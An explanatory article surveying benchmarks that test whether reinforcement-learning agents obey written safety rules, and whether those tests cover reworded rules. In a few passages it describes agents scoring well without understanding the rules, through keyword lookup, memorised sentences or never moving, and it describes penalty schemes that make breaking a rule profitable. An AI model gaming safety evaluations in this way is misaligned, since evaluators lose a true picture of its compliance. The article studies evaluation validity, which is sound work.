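# Do AI agents still follow written safety rules when the rules are reworded beyond their training templates?

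## Written safety rules, sentence templates and paraphrase

A written safety rule is a sentence in ordinary language that tells an AI agent what it must not do, whatever its task. One example is "Do not enter water more than 2 times." Anyone can write such a rule, whereas writing a formula or a piece of code for each hazard takes an expert. Researchers have built agents that receive a rule as text, and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that count how often the agents break it. Much of the text in these benchmarks comes from a few sentence patterns, so a good score doesn't show whether an agent has understood the rules or only got used to the patterns.

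Many of these agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the function that maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) put such an agent in a grid of tiles, as part of a benchmark named HazardWorld. The agent earns 1 point for collecting a ball, 2 for a box and 3 for a key. The grid also contains three hazards: lava, water and grass. At the start of each episode (one run of the task), the agent gets a rule about one or more of these hazards, and it should collect what it can without breaking the rule.

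### The constrained decision problem

Subtracting points for breaking a rule, the obvious way to enforce it, can fail when breaking the rule earns more than the penalty takes away. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The remedy is to choose an acceptable collision rate first and let training raise the fine until the car meets it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot check in advance which fine will produce the safety they want. A fine that is too small makes the agent unsafe, and one that is too large may keep it from learning anything.

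Researchers therefore keep reward and cost in separate accounts. The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, for which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) refers readers to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds cost functions and limits to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and allows only those policies whose expected costs stay within the limits. Yang and colleagues made the cost and the limit depend on a text:

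$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,x)\Big]\le h_C(x)$$

The policy $\pi$ receives the agent's observations and the rule text $x$. A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ is the average over the policy's episodes. At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes action $a_t$. $R$ is the reward for that step, and $J_R$ is the expected total reward. $C$ is the cost of the step, for example 1 if the agent steps onto the tile named in the rule and 0 if it does not, and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. The limit $h_C(x)$ is how much total cost the rule allows. If the limit is 0, every step onto the hazard is a violation, and if it is 5, violations start at the sixth such step.

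The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues set it to 0.99 for reward but to 1 for cost, which means cost is not discounted. The total cost is therefore the number of steps onto the hazard, which is what "more than 5 times" in a rule refers to.

The text of a rule therefore sets what counts as a cost and how much of it is allowed, so changing the text gives the agent a different problem, even on the same map with the same rewards. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, write this as a mapping from each rule to its own cost function, with values 0 and 1. Their agent gets the sentence but not the function, which it has to infer. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of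 Language Agents* (2025) extends the same mapping beyond grids and robots to agents whose actions are pieces of text, with "Do not reveal private data" as the sample rule.

Because $J_C$ is an average, an agent can stay within the limit and still break the rule often. Suppose the limit is 3, and the agent steps on lava six times in half of its episodes and never in the rest. Its expected cost is exactly 3, so the policy counts as allowed even though it breaks the rule in half of its episodes. Yang and colleagues leave the stricter aim of zero violations to future work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, still lists as a limitation that bounds on expected cost cannot certify individual actions.

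### Rules and instructions

An instruction is a sentence that tells an agent what to do. "Go to the red hat" is a typical case from Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*. The instruction defines the task, so an agent that ignores it will usually end up in the wrong place and earn nothing. (Usually, because if the hat is the only object in the room the agent can succeed without reading a word.)

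A safety rule does not change the task or its rewards. An agent that ignores "Do not enter water more than 0 times" can walk through water to the key and still collect the full 3 points. The violation shows up only if someone records violations separately from the points.

Ray and colleagues measured how far reward and safety violations can diverge. In their 18 simulated environments, program code rather than written rules defined what the robot must not touch or enter. Scores were scaled so that PPO, a standard learning algorithm trained on reward alone, had a return and a violation score of 1.0. The same algorithm with an adjustable penalty for violations reached a violation score of 0.026, but its return fell to 0.24, so comparing the two agents by reward alone would favor the one with more violations.

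The results with written rules are more mixed. Yang and colleagues included an agent that optimised reward and ignored all rules. In their robot environment, when the rules allowed no contact with a hazard, this agent earned more reward than any other but committed very many violations. On new tasks in the grid world, however, their own rule-reading agent earned more reward than the agent that ignored the rules, and broke fewer of them.

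A low violation count does not prove that an agent has read the rules, because an agent that stands still obeys every prohibition. The random agent that Yang and colleagues ran in the robot environment had fairly few violations because it hardly moved. For the same reason, findings about instructions may not carry over to rules. If a robot still fetches the right cup when someone rewords the request, that is at best indirect evidence that it would still keep off the lava if someone reworded the rule.

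Ray and colleagues also see an advantage in the separation. What a robot learns about assembling one product may be useless for the next, but the rule "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

### A toy template grammar

A template grammar is a small set of sentence patterns with slots, together with short lists of words that fill the slots. The following one has a single pattern:

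> Do not [touch / enter / cross] [lava / water / grass] more than [0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5] times.

Three verbs, three hazards and six numbers give 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 sentences. In a grid world, an agent can only make contact with a tile by stepping onto it, so the three verbs are equivalent. The 54 sentences therefore express only 3 × 6 = 18 distinct rules, with three wordings each. Outside the grid the verbs can differ in meaning, since a swimmer can enter a lake without crossing it. The number of rules in a grammar depends on the world the agent acts in and the cost function the builder attaches to each sentence, as well as on the English wording.

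Yang and colleagues gave crowdworkers the hazards and numbers in this example when collecting rules of this kind. One worker wrote, "You can get in lava, but only once." This sentence expresses one of the 18 rules, but it can't be produced by filling in the slots.

Templates are also common outside safety research. Luketina and colleagues found that most work combining reinforcement learning with language used sentences from a simple grammar and a limited vocabulary. They say researchers use such text because it is easy to get and lets them control how hard the problem is. Researchers need a lot of text because reinforcement learning can require millions or billions of interactions with the environment.

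A further reason to use templates for safety rules, and probably the strongest, is that the program that writes the rule can also check whether the agent followed it. For example, the program picks the hazard "water", the number 2 and the verb "enter", and prints "Do not enter water more than 2 times". It then sets a cost of 1 for each step onto water and a limit of 2. After the episode, it counts the steps onto water and compares the total with the limit. No person has to read the rule or watch the agent, and the label is wrong only if the program is. If a crowdworker writes the sentence, somebody has to check that it expresses the intended limit.

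The drawback of templates is that an in-template test, whose sentences come from the same template grammar as the training sentences, contains no new wording. If any eight of the 54 sentences are held back for such a test, every word in them still occurs in the training set, because even the rarest words, the numbers, appear in nine sentences each. The agent sees only new combinations of these words, and a simple lookup on the hazard and the number would be enough to pass. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem for language models, which is that held-out test data often have the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on them tends to overestimate what a model can do. Templates are still a fair test for a model that did not train on them. The paper's own test kit, CheckList, fills patterns with every combination of listed words, and it exposed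 many failures in models that had learned from other text.

### Paraphrases, near-miss rules and the two demands

Testing an agent on new wording requires sentences that differ in form but have the same meaning. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, report that researchers have no agreed definition of a paraphrase. Some require the same meaning in other words, others only "approximately the same meaning", and others count any two descriptions of one situation. One of the looser examples they list is a sentence about the price of a pound of rice, adapted for European readers to refer to half a kilo. The difference is small enough for a shopper to ignore, but in a rule about how much a robot may lift, the same change would raise the limit by about 46 grams.

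Safety rules need a stricter definition, under which a paraphrase is a different wording that permits and forbids exactly the same behaviour. In the notation above, two texts $x$ and $x'$ are paraphrases if they have the same cost function and the same limit. In the grid world, "Do not cross lava more than 1 time" and "You can get in lava, but only once" are paraphrases by this definition.

A near-miss rule, by contrast, is worded almost like another rule but has a different meaning. Replacing "more" with "fewer" in "Do not enter lava more than 5 times" requires the agent to enter the lava at least five times. Some near misses are subtler, such as changing "must not" to "should avoid", which keeps the hazard and the number but weakens the prohibition.

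An agent that reads rules must behave the same when a rule is paraphrased, but differently when it is replaced by one with similar wording and a different meaning. Testing for that difference requires a map where the two rules favour different routes. If the best route crosses lava only twice, the agent should take it whether the limit is 4 or 5 crossings, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it noticed the number.

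Passing one test means little without passing the other. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, apply both to language models that judge whether an agent has complied with a written safety policy. They point out that a judge that ignored the policy would pass the first test trivially and fail the second. The reverse is just as possible, because a reader that reacts to any change of words will react to paraphrases as well as near misses.

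Models have both overreacted to paraphrase and missed changes in meaning, at least with text that is neither rule nor instruction. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) tested a system that replied to technical-support chats, and scored how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in the real replies. Machine-made paraphrases of the chat lowered the score from 5.94 to 4.25, though some of that loss may come from bad paraphrases. Negating the main verb left the score about the same, at 6.06, when it should have fallen because the old reply no longer fitted.

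Ribeiro and colleagues found starker failures on near misses, which the models' overall accuracy did not reveal. The two models, BERT and RoBERTa, could tell with about 91% accuracy whether two questions from a web forum were duplicates. When given pairs that differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm, BERT wrongly called the questions duplicates in 98% of the pairs and RoBERTa in 34%.

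### Encoders

A policy computes with numbers, so the agent needs an encoder to turn each written rule into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The policy cannot distinguish two rules that have the same embedding, and it may treat two paraphrases as different rules if their embeddings are very different.

A from-scratch encoder learns only from the benchmark's own sentences. If trained on the toy grammar, it would not learn what "forbidden" or "once" means, because neither word occurs there. A pretrained encoder, such as the BERT model Lou and colleagues used for their agent, has first processed large amounts of ordinary text. Luketina and colleagues explain how such training can transfer knowledge between related words. "Scorpion" and "spider" appear near the same words, such as "venomous", so they get similar embeddings, and a system that has learned something about spiders can apply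 it to scorpions. This should help with paraphrases, but it may not help with near misses, since "more" and "fewer" also appear near the same words.

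## Where the sentences in safety-rule benchmarks come from

An encoder can fail on new wording only if the test contains new wording. Whether it does depends on who or what wrote the sentences, how many there are, and how the researchers divided them between training and test. The papers' labels don't reliably show how the sentences were written. Lou and colleagues call the HazardWorld rules "structured language", in contrast to their own free-form rules, but crowdworkers wrote the HazardWorld rules in their own words. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for "free-form natural language", but a program generated its sentences from templates.

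### Rules from crowdworkers

Yang and colleagues collected 984 rules for the HazardWorld grid and 2,381 for its robot environment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a description and a picture of the environment, the hazard to avoid, and one more fact. That fact was the number of contacts allowed (0 to 5) for a budget rule, the smallest safe distance for a relational rule, and a second hazard for a sequential rule, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." The worker then had to explain the situation to another person.

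A keyword script and a student removed entries that were off topic or didn't make clear what to avoid, such as "asdf" and "move foreward". The whole collection cost about $1,500, or roughly 45 cents per remaining sentence.

The workers wrote sentences that a short list of fill-in-the-blank templates would not produce. One invented special shoes that protect the agent from lava up to five times, and another gave grass an "explosion radius" of three.

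Yang and colleagues split the texts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. That gave 787 training and 197 test sentences for the grid, and 1,905 and 476 for the robot. The possible cost functions stayed the same, so the test sentences were new wordings of rules from the same set. This is close to a test of paraphrase, but the training sentences were also varied and written by people. If a third of the 984 grid sentences express one of the 18 possible budget rules, each rule has about 18 wordings, about 15 of them in the training set. An agent trained on 15 wordings of a rule may handle a new one far better than an agent trained on only one sentence pattern.

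The evaluation also changed the maps and rewards along with the wording. In the grid, the key's value went from 3 points to −3, and the robot environment gained four extra goals. If violations rise, the cause could be the new sentence, the new map or the new task. To isolate the effect of the wording, one would have to run the agent on the same new maps and rewards with its old training sentences, and compare the violation rates.

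The crowdworkers' sentences vary mostly in their verbs and structure, and much less in the names of the hazards. All the workers got the same kind of prompt, which already named the hazard, and in the published grid examples they write "lava", "water" and "grass", never "molten rock" or "pond". The keyword script may have reinforced this by dropping sentences that lacked the expected word. For the robot environment, workers wrote about "dark blue circles" and a "purple box", presumably because the prompt showed them those shapes. Splitting the sentences at random can also put one worker's sentences in both the training and test sets, so the two sets share that worker's writing habits. Holding out all the sentences from some workers would be a stricter test.

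Some of the sentences that passed the filter are also too loose to be strict paraphrases. "Waters are dangerous, so do not cross them" is on the list of valid relational rules, but it doesn't mention a distance. If the rule behind it requires the agent to stay two steps away, no reader could work that out from the text. An agent that breaks the intended rule may still have read the sentence correctly.

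### Rules from templates

The earliest of these studies, *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2020), trained agents on rules in "structured language" to avoid designing a new reward function for every task. The term suggests fixed sentence forms, but it is not strong evidence of them, given how Lou and colleagues use it for HazardWorld. Prakash and colleagues also report that their agents could transfer what they had learned to other tasks, but by transfer they do not mean handling other wordings.

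Dong and colleagues generated their sentences from recorded behaviour. They let an agent move at random through the HazardWorld grid and a robot task, and recorded what it did. A program called a descriptor then analysed each recording and described it using predefined templates. This produced matched pairs of a recording and a rule that the recording breaks. The study has over 200 rules, and the researchers wrote a checking function by hand for each one.

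The patterns are easy to see in the published examples. "Do not cross lava more than five times" and "Never reach grass more than five times" differ only in the opening, the verb and the hazard. In "Lava is dangerous. Don't touch them more than eight times!", the word "them" doesn't agree with "lava" and looks like a leftover from a pattern meant for plural objects. Some templates add a reason or a plea, such as a warning that the vase is very fragile.

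Three of the four types of rule resemble those in HazardWorld: limits on contact, forbidden sequences, and distances. Dong and colleagues call the fourth type mathematical. For example, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 for each step on one hazard and 2 for each step on another, and must not run out. The sentence gives no step limit, so the agent has to keep a running total. Two of the examples list grass and lava in opposite orders. Because "respectively" matches the numbers to the hazards in the order listed, this swap changes which hazard does more damage.

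Template sets contain more near-miss rules than paraphrases. Changing one slot or swapping two words produces a near-miss rule, but each new wording of the same rule requires someone to write another pattern.

Dong and colleagues' model spotted violations with 98% accuracy, but this is no evidence of how it handles new wordings. They split their pairs of recordings and sentences at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so a test pair could combine a new recording with a sentence that had already appeared many times in training. If a sentence occurs in ten pairs, the chance that all ten land in the test set is about one in ten million. Dong and colleagues collected many recordings for their 200 or so sentences, so almost every test sentence was very likely in the training set too.

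Policy training was similar, with each episode drawing a rule at random from a common pool. Dong and colleagues also tested their model in what they call a "constraint-shift" environment, a grid where a wall of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its reward. They changed the layout and hazards but don't describe rewording the rules.

*SCERL* (2022) combines language with safe reinforcement learning. It offers 20 text games, a record of safety violations, and a generator for more games of varying difficulty. The safety rules are part of the games' logic, and the benchmark's description doesn't mention a rule text that the agent receives. Such games can test whether an agent works out from a written scene that something is dangerous, but not whether it obeys a written prohibition in any wording.

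### Small sets and official texts

Lou and colleagues used 20 rules for each of their two tasks. In every episode, a rule told the agent to avoid one kind of hazard. The grid task has three kinds of hazard and the robot task has four, so there are about seven wordings per hazard in the grid task and five in the robot task. The wordings vary, but an agent could handle all the rules for a task by memorising 20 sentences. Lou and colleagues don't describe holding back any rule texts for testing.

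Lou and colleagues tuned the encoder in ten rounds, each with 128 random pairs of rules, so that rules about the same hazard would get similar embeddings. Twenty rules form only 190 different pairs, so if all 1,280 training pairs came from the same 20 rules, a typical pair appeared six or seven times.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, extended the approach to teams of agents, partly because the wording of traffic rules can vary between jurisdictions and change over time. Their benchmark, LaMaSafe, consists of a grid world, a robot environment and a highway where five cars learn to drive among five others. The highway uses rules 264, 265, 267 and 268 of the UK Highway Code. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark's rules as realistic and human-provided, but do not give the total number of sentences.

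Wang and colleagues tuned the encoder on a separate set of rules from the one the policies later trained on. They used 30 triplets in each of 95 rounds, each made up of a rule, a second rule with a similar meaning and an unrelated third. The policies had no such separation, and Wang and colleagues don't report a test in which a trained team gets a familiar rule in new words.

One experiment tested whether the rule text matters by replacing the rule's embedding with random numbers. In a robot task with two agents, this raised the violation cost from 5.8 to 34.5, higher than the 22.4 of a baseline that did not try to reduce violations. The embedding's content clearly mattered, but the part of the system that predicts costs during training uses the same embedding, so the random numbers also spoiled the signal the agents learned from. The result also doesn't show how the agents would react to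 a paraphrase, which is a much smaller change.

In both studies, a language model condenses each rule that people supplied into a short, plain sentence before the policy receives it. Wang and colleagues prompt the model to remove superfluous modifiers, replace synonyms with a standard term and match the sentence to templates that describe the environment. This could be a sensible defence against rewording, but a varied collection of rules may reach the policy as a fairly uniform one, in which case counting the original sentences overstates how much variety the policy has handled.

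The written descriptions of what the agent observes are also uniform. Both systems compare these descriptions with the rule to predict a violation, and both use a program to produce them. Lou and colleagues' program uses predefined templates. Wang and colleagues' program uses hand-written translation rules, which they warn are brittle when the format of the observations changes.

A small set of sentences covers less variety, but with only 20, a researcher can check that each one has the right cost function. If the people who write the rules also built the environment, they know what its objects are called and which distinctions it can represent, so they are unlikely to write sentences that their system wasn't designed to handle.

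### Rules from documents and language models

Some newer benchmarks take their text from existing documents or have language models write it. The examples below are from 2025 and 2026, and there are probably others.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than HazardWorld, gathered 203 safety rules for laboratory robots. Of these, 71 came from safety manuals, 62 were hazard statements from PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and 20 came from chemical safety references. Experts wrote the other 50 with robot controllers in mind. The team then added paraphrases, which brought the total to 812, an average of four wordings per rule. Five annotators reviewed every rule and paraphrase and decided by majority vote.

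The PubChem statements follow the GHS, an international system for labelling chemicals that prescribes standard phrases. Some of the safety text that a laboratory robot would have to read is therefore formulaic even outside benchmarks, and an in-template test is fairly realistic for that text. It is less realistic for a manual or a note from a colleague.

The benchmark has three kinds of split. The first is a random 80/20 split. If this was a split by sentence, and each rule has four wordings, a test sentence would have a 99% chance of having at least one other wording of the same rule in the training set. The second holds out one source at a time, for example by training on manuals, references and expert rules and testing on PubChem statements. This tests wording from outside the training sources, but the rules change along with the wording, so a failure could come from an unfamiliar hazard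 as easily as from an unfamiliar sentence. The third holds out rules about hydrochloric acid, but it has only nine test examples.

The model trained on these sentences is a parser rather than an agent in the sense used so far. It turns a rule into a structured record, which a separate monitoring program enforces on the robot, so the robot's policy never receives the written rule.

*SAFEMIND* (2025) uses language models, including DeepSeek and Qwen3, to write the text. Its benchmark, SafeMindBench, has 5,558 samples, each with an image and a request to a household agent or similar. The models started from a few high-risk examples taken from older benchmarks. A script checked that the agent could carry out each new task, people filtered the results, and a random selection of the approved tasks served as examples for the next round. This process is meant to broaden the range of hazards, but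 it probably broadens the range of writing styles less, because models write every new sentence after reading sentences that other models wrote.

Most of the samples contain no stated rule, so the agent has to notice the danger itself, for example that a cat is sitting in the microwave it is supposed to turn on. Only 750 samples include a constraint expressed in words. In one, the agent must pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. That constraint is part of a particular task, so it is closer to an instruction than to a rule.

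SafeMindBench tests existing models and has no training sentences of its own, so its wording does not follow templates they were trained on. Its paired samples contrast a safe request with a dangerous one, or a safe scene with a dangerous one, but it does not compare two wordings of the same constraint. *SAFEMIND* lists five similar benchmarks with between 161 and 9,435 samples. Even a large benchmark cannot show whether agents follow reworded rules unless some of its samples have the same meaning in different words.

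In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, the system learns its constraints, in text form, from positive and negative demonstrations. It is tested in a text-based navigation world where the danger zones change. As in several of the other studies, the environment changes, but whether the system would follow reworded constraints remains open.

### The audit in one table

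The last column shows whether the test included sentences that the source of the training text could not have produced. Human-written sets have no generator in the strict sense, so for those the column shows whether the test wordings were new.

| Study | Who or what wrote the sentences | How many | What was split | New wording in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Unclear ("structured language") | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
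| Yang and colleagues (HazardWorld) | Crowdworkers | 984 for the grid, 2,381 for the robot | Sentences, 80/20, with the same underlying rules | Yes, but the training sentences were also varied |
| *SCERL* | No rule text described | 20 games, plus a generator | Unclear | Does not apply |
| Lou and colleagues | People, according to the paper | 20 per task | No split of sentences described | None described |
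| Dong and colleagues | A program with templates | Over 200 | Pairs of recording and sentence, 80/20 | No |
| Wang and colleagues (LaMaSafe) | People, according to the paper, with four rules from the Highway Code | No total given | Separate rules for tuning the encoder | None reported for the trained agents |
| *SAFEMIND* | Language models, with human checks | 5,558 samples, 750 with a stated constraint | No training set | Does not apply |
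| Yang, Ji and colleagues (LabGuard) | Documents and experts, plus paraphrases | 203 rules, 812 sentences | By source, by chemical, and at random | Yes, when a source is held out, but for a parser |

### Whether anyone has run the direct test

The direct test would be to train an agent on templated safety rules and then give it paraphrases that someone wrote without the templates. No study in the table is known to have done this. A search for other studies that did found none, but it was too brief to rule them out.

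None of these three studies trains an agent on templated safety rules and then tests it on new wording. Dong and colleagues use templated training but include no new wording in the test, while HazardWorld tests new wording without templated training. LabGuard gives sentences from unfamiliar sources to a parser, not to an agent that has to navigate around a hazard.

There is evidence that models trained on templated instructions can do badly on instructions in human language. *Unnatural Language Processing* (2020) explains that a hand-built grammar gives each command only a few plausible sentences, and that models trained only on such sentences face "catastrophic distributional shifts" when given the language people use. Its example is a benchmark in which a drone follows instructions. A similar drop in performance seems likely for rules, but the drone result can't show how large it would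 be, or whether an agent that fails to understand a prohibition would ignore it or become too cautious to move.

The missing experiment would need little new data. Dong and colleagues' grid is a version of Yang and colleagues' grid, with the same three hazards. An experimenter could train an agent on the templated rules and then test it on the crowdworkers' sentences that match a rule from training, leaving out vague ones such as the warning about crossing water. Dong and colleagues end the episode at the first violation, while Yang and colleagues' budget rules count violations, so the experimenter would have to choose one method. As a control, the experimenter would also test the agent on template sentences with the same meanings, on the same maps and with the same rewards. Any difference in violations beyond chance would then come from the wording.

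## How an agent can score well without understanding the rules

Until someone runs that experiment, we can't rule out that agents score well on templated rules by doing something much simpler than understanding them. The toy grammar, with three verbs, three hazards and six numbers, shows how simple that can be.

### A lookup that solves the toy grammar

A few lines of code can interpret all 54 sentences correctly. The program searches the sentence for "lava", "water" or "grass" and counts each tile of that kind as 1 toward the limit. It then finds the digit in the sentence and uses it as the limit. For "Do not cross water more than 2 times", it returns water and 2.

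The program needs only two word lists, one with three hazards and one with six digits. It skips the verb, which makes no difference in the grid world. It also skips "do not" and "more than", the words that make the sentence a prohibition with an upper limit, because they appear in all 54 sentences and don't distinguish one rule from another. It ignores word order too, so "times 2 than water not more cross do" gives the same result as "do not cross water more than 2 times".

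Training changes a neural network to reduce its errors. A from-scratch encoder that computes the same thing as the program makes no errors on these sentences, even though it contains no literal word list, so nothing in the data would push it to learn what "not" means.

The program's output is similar to what a real agent has used. Yang and colleagues gave their agent a constraint interpreter, which turns the rule and the agent's current view into a map of forbidden tiles and a predicted limit. A researcher can therefore test how the agent interprets a rule separately from how it behaves, by entering a reworded rule and checking whether the map still marks the lava.

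An agent can even score well without reading the rules. Every rule in the toy grammar sets an upper limit, so an agent that never steps on lava, water or grass obeys all 54 rules. If the best route on each map avoids all hazards, this agent also earns as much as one that reads the rules. To detect such an agent, the tester needs maps where the best route includes some of the steps onto hazards that the rule allows.

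### Rewordings that break the lookup

The program fails on many sentences that a person would find easy. The first two sentences in the table below are made up, and crowdworkers wrote the other four for Yang and colleagues.

| Rule | Correct reading | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not enter molten rock more than 2 times." | Lava, limit 2 | No hazard, limit 2 |
| "Water is fine, but do not enter lava more than 2 times." | Lava, limit 2 | Water, limit 2 |
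| "You can get in lava, but only once." | Lava, limit 1 | Lava, no limit |
| "You cannot step on the lava block at all." | Lava, limit 0 | Lava, no limit |
| "Always stay 1 step away from lava" | Keep a distance from lava | Lava, limit 1 |
| "The water should only be stepped on a max of 5 times." | Water, limit 5 | Water, limit 5 |

When a rule says "molten rock", the program finds no hazard and sets no penalty, so the agent walks through lava as if there were no rule. Adding "molten rock" to the word list would handle this wording, but not a rule that says "magma".

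When a sentence names two hazards, the program picks the first, so here it restricts water, which the rule allows, and leaves lava unrestricted. Picking the last hazard instead would work for this sentence but fail on "Do not enter lava more than 2 times, though water is fine." Crowdworkers also wrote such sentences, including a rule that begins "You may touch the water first, but the lava is dangerous" and goes on to forbid lava afterwards.

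If the sentence has no digit, the result depends on the program's default. A default limit of 0 would be right for "at all" but too strict for "once". The rule about staying one step away is more dangerous because the program finds both a hazard and a digit, so its answer looks complete. That answer lets the agent step onto lava once, when the agent should not even get close.

The program handles the last sentence correctly, although no template produced it. Human paraphrases can therefore be a poor test. If most of them keep the hazard's usual name and the digit, the lookup will still score well, and so might an encoder that has learned to do the same thing. Such an encoder's failures on the other sentences are harder to predict. The encoder might treat an unfamiliar word as no rule, or as some other rule from its training.

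### The same sentence in training and test

This program would fail on the templates that Dong and colleagues used. "Please touch water less than three times" allows two contacts, whereas "more than five times" in another of their rules allows five, so the number alone doesn't give the limit. Their sequential rules name two hazards, and the order matters. But there are only a little over 200 rules, so a lookup table with one entry per sentence could cover them all, as long as every test sentence is in the table.

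Their random split of pairs makes this very likely, because a test pair usually combines a new recording with a sentence from training. If an experimenter replaced each sentence in the training and test sets with an arbitrary code, such as "rule 37", a model could still learn what breaks rule 37 from enough recordings, without seeing any English.

Dong and colleagues' model has one encoder for recordings and another, based on BERT, for rules. Training moves the embeddings of a recording and a rule closer together if the recording breaks the rule, and further apart if it does not. The model then flags a violation if the similarity between the two embeddings is above a threshold.

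The model had an accuracy of 0.98 and an AUC of 0.98. The AUC means that a randomly chosen violation has a 98% chance of getting a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen non-violation. The model flagged 98% of the violations (recall), and 81% of the cases it flagged were violations (precision). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89.

Precision is lower than accuracy because violations were rare. If $p$ is the share of violations in the data, a recall of 0.982 means the model missed $0.018p$, and a precision of 0.808 means its false alarms were $0.982p \times 0.192/0.808 = 0.234p$. These errors add up to the 2% that the model got wrong, so $p$ is about 0.08, or roughly 0.06 to 0.10 given the rounding of the accuracy figure. In 1,000 comparisons there would be about 80 violations, of which the model caught 78 or 79, and about 19 false alarms. A model that always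 answered "no violation" would have an accuracy of about 0.92, so precision and recall are more informative than accuracy.

These are good results for judging recordings against familiar sentences, but they would be the same if the model had learned each sentence as an arbitrary code. BERT's earlier training may well help the model with new wordings, but these results don't test that. Less importantly, Dong and colleagues describe the data for this experiment as a batch of pairs, without stating that it came from the test set. They also chose the threshold from the curve that the AUC summarises, which may make the accuracy, precision and recall slightly higher than they would be on new data.

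Stricter splits hold out sentences, rules or whole ways of phrasing. The table below shows which shortcuts would pass each split of the toy grammar.

| What the tester holds out | What is new in the test | Table of whole sentences | Table of hazard and number pairs | Two separate word lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of recording and sentence | The recording | Passes | Passes | Passes |
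| Random sentences | The verb in this combination | Fails | Nearly always passes | Passes |
| All three wordings of some rules | The combination of hazard and number | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Sentences from outside the grammar | The wording | Fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |

An agent can still score well using the table of hazard and number pairs when the sentences are split at random into training and test sets, because each rule has three wordings. If the tester holds out 11 of the 54 sentences, there is a 97% chance that the training set contains at least one other wording of a given test sentence's rule.

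### Tests that hold out combinations

Researchers have studied for years whether a network that has learned the parts of a sentence can understand a new arrangement of them, an ability called compositional generalisation. Most of this work uses instructions rather than rules, as do all four benchmarks below.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command translates into exactly one sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. A network reads the command and writes out the actions, with no grid to move around in, and it must get the whole sequence right.

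When Lake and Baroni split the commands randomly, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. Even when trained on only 4% of the commands, a network scored about 93%. But the test commands were made of pieces the networks had seen in training. With only 2% of the commands in the training set, every simple command in the test set, alone or as half of a longer command, still appeared there an average of eight times.

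They then held out some combinations from training. In one experiment, the network saw "jump" only by itself, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in the full range of commands. They tested it on "jump twice" and other commands containing "jump", and the best network got 1.2% right. In the toy grammar, this would be like training on only one sentence about grass, "Do not enter grass more than 0 times", and testing on sentences about grass with other limits.

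The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the network had seen the action of turning left in many contexts, including commands like "walk left". Adding longer commands with "jump" to the training data also raised the score on the rest, to 38.3% with 8 different commands and 88.4% with 32. When the test required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

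The network's embeddings suggest why it failed on "jump". On a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, while the command closest to "jump" had a similarity to it of only 0.15. The network had not learned to treat "jump" as the same kind of command as "run", so it didn't apply "twice" to it.

SCAN soon drew criticism for being too easy to solve in the wrong way. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that it "allows too simple models to shine" and proposes a harder variant. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two follow-up studies. One found more signs of generalisation when the test rearranged familiar words, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. The other found that convolutional networks, a different design, did better but made unsystematic errors.

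*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) presents gSCAN, a benchmark that adds a grid with several objects to each command the network gets, such as "walk to the red square cautiously". The same words can now require different actions, because which object is "the small circle" depends on the other circles in the grid.

The random split in gSCAN has the same structure as a random split of recordings and rules. Every test instruction also appears in training, paired with more than 170 different grids, so only the test grid is new. The baseline network scored 97.69% on this split. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this and use the split only to check that a network can follow the instructions at all. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), which evaluates another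 model on gSCAN, also warns that the random condition "does not represent generalization performance".

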